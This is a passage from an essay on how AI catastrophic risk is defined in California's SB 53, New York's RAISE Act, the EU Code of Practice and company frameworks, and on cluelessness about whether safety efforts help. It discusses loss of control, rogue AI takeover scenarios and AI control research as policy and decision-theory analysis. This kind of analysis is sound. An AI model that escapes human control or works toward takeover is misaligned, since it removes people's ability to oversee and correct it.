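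SB 53 excludes information that people could already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a public textbook, but not to a competitor's chatbot. At least for information, this rules out the sliding baseline that let the sixth company claim to add nothing. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including lawful military uses of AI, however many people they kill.

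The single-incident rule does the most to exclude diffuse harm. If a criminal group used AI to steal $10 million in each of 200 separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near $1 billion. Meta's framework could cover these frauds under its heading for automated scams. SB 53 probably would not, unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident.

The definition determines what developers have to assess and disclose, not whether a model is legal. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

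### New York's change of wording

The earlier bill for New York's RAISE Act set a stricter test, under which a harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended Act uses almost the same definition as California, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the single-incident requirement. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026).

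The change matters for rare disasters. Suppose that releasing a certain model has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that kills thousands of people. The attack is not a probable consequence of the release. But if the developer knows how the model would help the attackers, the risk is foreseeable, and a 2% chance of thousands of deaths is surely material. The older wording would have excluded this risk as unlikely, despite its clear pathway and enormous expected harm.

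### Europe's four risks

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The Code names four such risks, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also adopts:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
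- harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to distort elections or public opinion.

For each systemic risk, a company that signs the Code has to develop scenarios of how its model could lead to the harm. This requires pathways, much as Meta's first criterion does. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

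Of the four risks the Code names, harmful manipulation least resembles an explosion or an outbreak, because its effect may come from millions of small messages. OpenAI still has no settled way to measure it. The company estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

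### One sudden harm and one gradual harm

Two hypothetical cases show how the rules differ. In the sudden case, a novice follows an AI model's instructions to make a known pathogen, which he could not have made with the tools of 2021, and its release kills 5,000 people. In the gradual case, companies and governments spend twenty years replacing most workers with AI systems that do exactly as they are told, and citizens lose the bargaining power they had because they were needed.

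| Rule | Sudden attack | Gradual loss of bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework | Covered | Probably not: the harm unfolds slowly, and no scenario for testing a single model represents it |
| OpenAI's framework | Covered | Probably not: no test of a model's abilities closely tracks the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Covered, unless the same help was publicly available from a source other than AI | Not covered: no single incident and no listed conduct |
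| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Covered on nearly the same terms | Not covered, for the same reasons |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered by name | Not one of the four named risks, but a company could identify it as a risk to society as a whole |

The rules also differ on smaller attacks. If the pathogen killed 200 people, the attack would count as catastrophic under the California and New York rules but would fall far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or injuries.

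The rules use "loss of control" for a model that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down, which leaves out the gradual case, where every model obeys its owner. Meta comes closest to covering it. In a separate list of dangers that need more research, it mentions that people might slowly lose the ability to oversee AI as they come to depend on it. In Kasirzadeh's story of accumulating harms, the state laws could cover the cyberattack that cuts off the electricity, if an AI system carried it out without meaningful oversight, but not the years of lost trust before it.

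### What a list is good for

A law against contributing in any way to a catastrophe would be impossible to obey. When lawmakers name weapons, cyberattacks and escapes from control, companies know what to test for and regulators have something to check. A developer that never tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen has plainly ignored a danger named in the law. It is much harder to say what a developer should have done about an unnamed danger it never considered.

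A list of dangers also goes out of date. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine the companies the law covers. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law has no regular process for reconsidering which dangers it covers.

Lawmakers could extend the rules to some slower harms and still keep them precise, for example by adding up the losses from similar incidents over a year, which would cover the 200 frauds. Responsibility for the loss of bargaining power is harder to assign. A developer can test its model for skill in biology before release, but not for its effect on workers' share of national income, which depends on every other company's models and on what employers do with them. A government can measure that share, so it makes more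 sense to give the duty to monitor it to the government than to any one developer.

### Preparing without a list

Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan favour protection that depends much less on predicting the pathway. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its abilities. If they are right, institutions have some time to prepare.

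A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers will cope better when they fail, so nobody has to predict whether the cause will be a faulty update or a cyberattack by a criminal or an AI system.

The value of a resilience programme depends on how much risk the list has missed. Suppose three listed pathways each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade, and all unlisted pathways together have a 2% chance. These chances are small enough to add, so the total is about 5%. Rules that halve the risk from each listed pathway reduce the total by 1.5 percentage points. A resilience programme that stops three in ten catastrophes of every kind also reduces it by 1.5 points (0.3 × 5). If the unlisted pathways have a 5% chance instead, the total is about 8% and the programme reduces it by 2.4 points, while the rules still reduce it by 1.5. If there are no unlisted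 pathways, the programme reduces the total by only 0.9 points.

The calculation assumes that resilience works equally well against everything, which it won't. Spare hospital beds help in an ordinary epidemic but would do little against a disease that infected most of the population within weeks. Resilience also shifts the cost to taxpayers, who usually pay for the beds, whereas a company that has to make its model safer pays for the danger it creates. And resilience can't easily protect people from gradually losing their bargaining power, because they would need that power to make a government maintain its institutions.

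Resilience is also easy to promise in vague terms. If a ministry promises only to make the health service "more resilient", no one can check whether it has done so. It could instead promise that every large hospital will be able to run for a week without its computers, which an inspector can test by switching them off in a drill.

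## Do efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe pass the same tests?

No drill can show whether a new law, a safety technique or a cautious company makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Saying that one of them does is a causal claim about the future, just like saying that AI will cause a catastrophe. The claim needs a pathway from the action to a lower risk. It also has to pass Hansson's test of alternative effects, which it fails if the action is just as likely to raise the risk.

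### Precautions that backfire

Friederich doubts that many efforts to reduce existential risk would pass. One of his examples is research on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The research could reduce warming in six steps:

1. Scientists learn whether the method is feasible.
2. They tell policymakers that it is an option.
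3. Governments make concrete plans to use it.
4. They release the particles.
5. The particles deflect some sunlight.
6. The atmosphere ends up cooler than it would otherwise have been.

But step two could also lead policymakers to try less hard to cut emissions, because they know they have a fallback, and so the research could lead to more warming overall. The particles would also change rainfall. Each of these effects would probably occur in many different circumstances, so they are not butterfly effects, and we can't assume that they cancel out. The net effect is also hard to measure in advance, since even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions.

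Friederich thinks that opposing routes of this kind are "the rule, not the exception" when people try to reduce existential risks. A country that gives up some of its nuclear weapons may make a first strike against it more tempting, because it has fewer left to retaliate with. Research on dangerous pathogens can cause an outbreak. Publicising a danger may give ideas to people who want to do harm.

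His AI example is a developer that cares about safety and tries to stay ahead of less careful rivals. If it succeeds, a more careful developer will control the most powerful systems. But its efforts may also bring those systems sooner, before researchers agree on how to stop them from pursuing catastrophic goals.

Suppose a careless company will build the first very powerful system if a careful company stays out of the race, and that system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has an even chance of getting there first, and its own system would carry a 5% risk. But the competition makes the careless company hurry, which raises the risk from its system to 13%. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 13% = 9%, which is below the original 10%, so joining helps. If hurrying instead raises the careless company's risk to 17%, the overall risk is 11%, and joining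 does harm. The careful company's founders may sincerely believe the lower figure and its critics the higher one, and they can't test who is right because the race happens only once.

The objection that a precaution might backfire also needs a mechanism. Without one, it is a mere possibility argument and would count against every precaution ever taken. Someone who opposes requiring an officer's approval for a nuclear counter-strike has to explain how the requirement could cause a war, and why this is about as likely as a war started by a false alarm. Friederich names mechanisms, but his examples show only that precautions could raise the risk as well as lower it, not that the two effects are equally strong. He allows that some precautions may have no serious downside, though he finds it surprisingly hard to think of promising candidates.

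### A range instead of a number

When there are real reasons on both sides, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, a single probability can look much too exact. Daniel Ellsberg's urn puzzle shows why. The urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense if they expect fewer than 30 black balls. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they expect more than 30, so no single probability for black fits both choices.

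Some philosophers therefore represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of just one. If the functions assign different exact probabilities to an event, the person has an imprecise probability for it, such as "between 30% and 80%".

To see what this does to a decision, imagine an AI safety project that is worth +5 if it works and −5 if it backfires. If p is the probability that it works, its expected value is

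5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5.

If p can be anywhere from 30% to 80%, the project's expected value ranges from −2 to +3, while doing nothing is worth 0. Under the maximality rule, we should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. The project is better than doing nothing on some of these functions and worse on others, so the rule leaves the two options unranked and permits either.

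The options are unranked rather than tied, because any small bonus would break a tie. If the project also brought a guaranteed benefit worth 1, its range would become −1 to +4 and the options would still be unranked. The bonus would have to be greater than 2 to rank the project higher. Without such a bonus, a person may still choose the project, but she can't justify her choice by saying that its expected consequences are better.

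Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, applies this rule to charity. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. Saving the life seems clearly better if we count only the direct effects, but a larger or smaller population also has long-run effects, such as a minute change in the probability of human extinction. Mogensen argues that a reasonable set of probabilities will include at least one on which Make-A-Wish does more good, so a person who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer to save the life.

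He also doesn't think we can avoid the problem by working directly on extinction risk, including the risk from AI. We lack good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and their results may take so long to appear that we could never observe them.

Mogensen grants that he can't prove our probabilities must be so spread out, and that his argument rests largely on intuition. He is even inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are right, but doesn't know how to defend them without playing down our uncertainty. Another problem is that the maximality rule can let you pass up a guaranteed profit. In an example of Adam Elga's, you can take two bets on the same event. One pays $15 if it doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your probability for the event ranges from 30% to 80%, the rule lets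 you turn down each bet in turn and end up with nothing.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni reaches a more sweeping conclusion. He set out his argument in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in a June 2026 summary titled *Cluelessness*, as Greaves's paper is. The argument concerns impartial altruism, the aim of doing as much good as possible for everyone, however far away in space or time.

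Someone who bets on a die can list every outcome. Someone who wants to improve the whole future can describe many outcomes only in vague terms, such as "AI takes over", and hasn't thought of others at all. This is unawareness. DiGiovanni's argument has three premises:

1. The normative premise is about what a preference needs. To prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we must have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. A rule of thumb isn't enough unless we have reason to think that it tracks those consequences.
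2. The conceptual premise is that if our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason. We can't get round this by making up an exact expected value, or by forcing ourselves to make a best guess, because we would have no more reason to choose one answer than another.
3. The empirical premise is that our picture of the total consequences of any action is in fact that coarse.

If all three are true, impartial altruism doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. In DiGiovanni's view, we can still have other reasons to act, such as reasons to be honest or compassionate, because those don't depend on the total consequences.

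### Less risk, but a better future?

DiGiovanni's main example is work on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. He divides possible long-run futures into four kinds and makes what he calls wild guesses about how good each would be and how the work would change its probability. The table gives two versions of his calculation, which differ in a single number.

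| Future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value in version A | Value in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people settle space | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people settle space | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Change in expected value** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

For version A, the sum is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058.

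In both versions, the work makes a takeover by rogue AI two percentage points less likely, as its supporters intend. It does harm overall in version B only because the future that benevolent people build turns out worse than the one rogue AI would have built. DiGiovanni wonders, for example, whether people might cooperate less than AIs, or reflect less carefully before permanently locking in their values.

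In another pair of versions, the work may backfire, as in Friederich's examples. It lowers the probability of a takeover by half a percentage point in one version and raises it by the same amount in the other, and the total changes from +0.0005 to −0.0045. DiGiovanni suggests that control research might speed up AI development or make companies complacent.

Whether a catastrophe pathway is real and whether an intervention makes the whole future better are therefore separate questions. In the table, the danger from rogue AI is real and the work reduces it, but we still don't know whether the future improves. A sceptic who cites DiGiovanni to show that AI isn't dangerous has misread him, since his argument gives no reason to think a takeover is less likely. Showing that a takeover is likely also isn't enough to show that a particular project would improve the whole future.

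Most public decisions depend on a more modest claim, that an intervention makes a catastrophe less likely at an acceptable cost. A government that wants to keep its citizens alive doesn't have to compare civilisations that might exist in a million years. On DiGiovanni's scale, the deaths of everyone now alive would matter very little compared with the value of settling space, but most people would think preventing them reason enough to act. He accepts that we can often make justified choices about local goals. But he suspects that the arrival of superintelligent AI will be so unfamiliar that we can't trust efforts to stop a catastrophe to help more than they harm, even in the near term. That suspicion is the part of his argument that matters for a government, and whether it is right depends on the details of each effort.

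### When is a best guess good enough?

One response is to keep using single probabilities and admit that they are shaky. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) treats cluelessness as a sign that a best guess is fragile and that we have reasonable prospects of improving it. It then makes sense to investigate the unknowns that matter most, even if they are hard to study. For the malaria charity, that means studying how population affects technological progress rather than refining the estimate of how many children the nets save. For the careful AI company, it would mean studying how much its rivals hurry.

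DiGiovanni replies that an exact expected value for the whole future is arbitrary, not just fragile, because nothing favours it over many other values. Even if our hunches do slightly better than chance in short-term forecasting, we don't know how to weigh that against the biases that determine which possibilities occur to us.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) call this confidence unjustified and cite Friederich's cases of backfiring. Neither side settles the matter in general, because the answer depends on how strong the opposing routes are for a given effort.

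Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions involve unawareness too. Nobody can list everything that might follow from taking a job, but people don't conclude that they have no reason to take it. DiGiovanni answers that the degree of unawareness matters. A comparison becomes untrustworthy when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details, and he thinks comparisons of total consequences are well past that point.

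It is hard to say where that point is. An entrant in a 2026 essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument ranked choices from the clearest to the least clear. Almost anyone would say we are justified in not pressing a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Stopping an AI that is trying to wipe out humanity is nearly as clear, though if its attempt went ahead and failed, the survivors might be better prepared for the next one. Stopping a nuclear first strike is less clear, and trying to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously is less clear still, since it might make the government quicker to retaliate.

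The two ends still differ even though the boundary between them is blurred. But DiGiovanni also says that every real choice lies on the far side of that boundary, and it is hard to be confident of this without a fairly good idea of where the boundary is.

DiGiovanni offers some evidence from the past mistakes of people who tried to do good on a large scale. In a 2026 question-and-answer session, *AMA*, he suggested that many people who care about animals thought it clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef, until they realised that people might eat smaller animals instead and so kill many more of them. A questioner replied that such cases seldom involve anything new. By 2011, for instance, Nick Bostrom had a name for the danger of drawing attention to a harmful technology, so campaigners who later did this had misjudged a known risk. DiGiovanni answered that the campaigners had known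 of the risk only vaguely and had not understood the specific ways it could come about.

Both descriptions may fit, but they suggest different remedies. If campaigners misjudged a risk they knew about, they could do better by examining each route more carefully. Studying known routes will help much less if new ones keep appearing.

### The essay competition

The competition drew 76 essays. Aldred (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reports that the judges awarded smaller prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had all published work defending similar conclusions, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument withstands criticism.

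The winning essay argued that even someone with imprecise probabilities can rule out some actions. Suppose there are two reasonable probability functions. Option A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, option B is worth 0 and 10, and option C is worth 4 on both. Tossing a coin to decide between A and B has an expected value of 5 on both functions, so it is better than C on either one. At least one preference is therefore justified, that of the coin toss over C, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong.

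One judge admired this argument but thought an option gets very little support from being the best on a single probability function. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one function but terrible on another, on which leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects to the maximality rule itself. Vinding, in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so a single extreme one shouldn't overturn a verdict on which all the others agree. A project whose expected value ranges from −0.01 to +3 is unranked against doing nothing, but one that ranges from +0.01 to +3 is better. Vinding's alternative is to measure how strongly the evidence favours an option. One formula takes the difference between the midpoints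 of two ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. For the project worth between −2 and +3, compared with doing nothing, this gives

0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2,

or a mild preference for the project. For the range from −0.01 to +3 it gives about 0.99.

This seems a fairer description of the second case than "unranked", but the score depends on where the range ends. If the first project's worst expected value were −4 instead of −2, its score would be −0.5 / 3.5, or about −0.14, and we would mildly prefer to do nothing. One of the judges similarly complained that the edges of the range are hopelessly fuzzy in practice.

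### Setting aside what we can't judge

Kollin and colleagues, who include DiGiovanni and Clifton, develop a different way out, which they call bracketing. We set aside the effects about which we are clueless and decide on the rest. In their version of the charity example, the nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 30% if the money goes to the wish, and somewhere between 30% and 80% if it goes to the nets. The wish is then worth

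1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6,

while the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15, so the options are unranked. If we bracket out future generations, the nets win by 10 to 1.

Bracketing can be done bottom-up, by ignoring each person for whom we can't tell which option is better, or top-down, by looking for the largest groups of people for which we can tell which option is better overall. Suppose one option certainly gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and also gives 10 to either Bob or Carol, while the other gives Ann nothing but gives 20 to either Bob or Carol. Under both options, we have no idea which of the two would benefit. Bottom-up bracketing ignores both Bob and Carol and favours the option that helps Ann, even though the other option does more good in total whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version.

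*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), another pseudonymous prize-winning entry, defends the version they rejected. It argues that our reasons to help come from individual people, so the total shouldn't override Ann's complaint when nobody else has a clear one. DiGiovanni found this persuasive up to a point, but he doubts that any well-founded kind of bracketing will tell us what to do. Giving away nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't weigh the two groups against each other.

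Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work whose benefits come soon. This needn't exclude work on AI risk. If a catastrophe could happen within the next few decades, an effort that makes it less likely helps people who are already alive, whatever it does to the far future. But we would have to know that it makes the catastrophe less likely. The careful company can't show this if joining the race might change the risk from 10% to either 9% or 11%. The case for keeping an officer in charge of nuclear missiles is stronger, because she could notice a false alarm and nobody has named a comparably strong route by which her presence would start a war.
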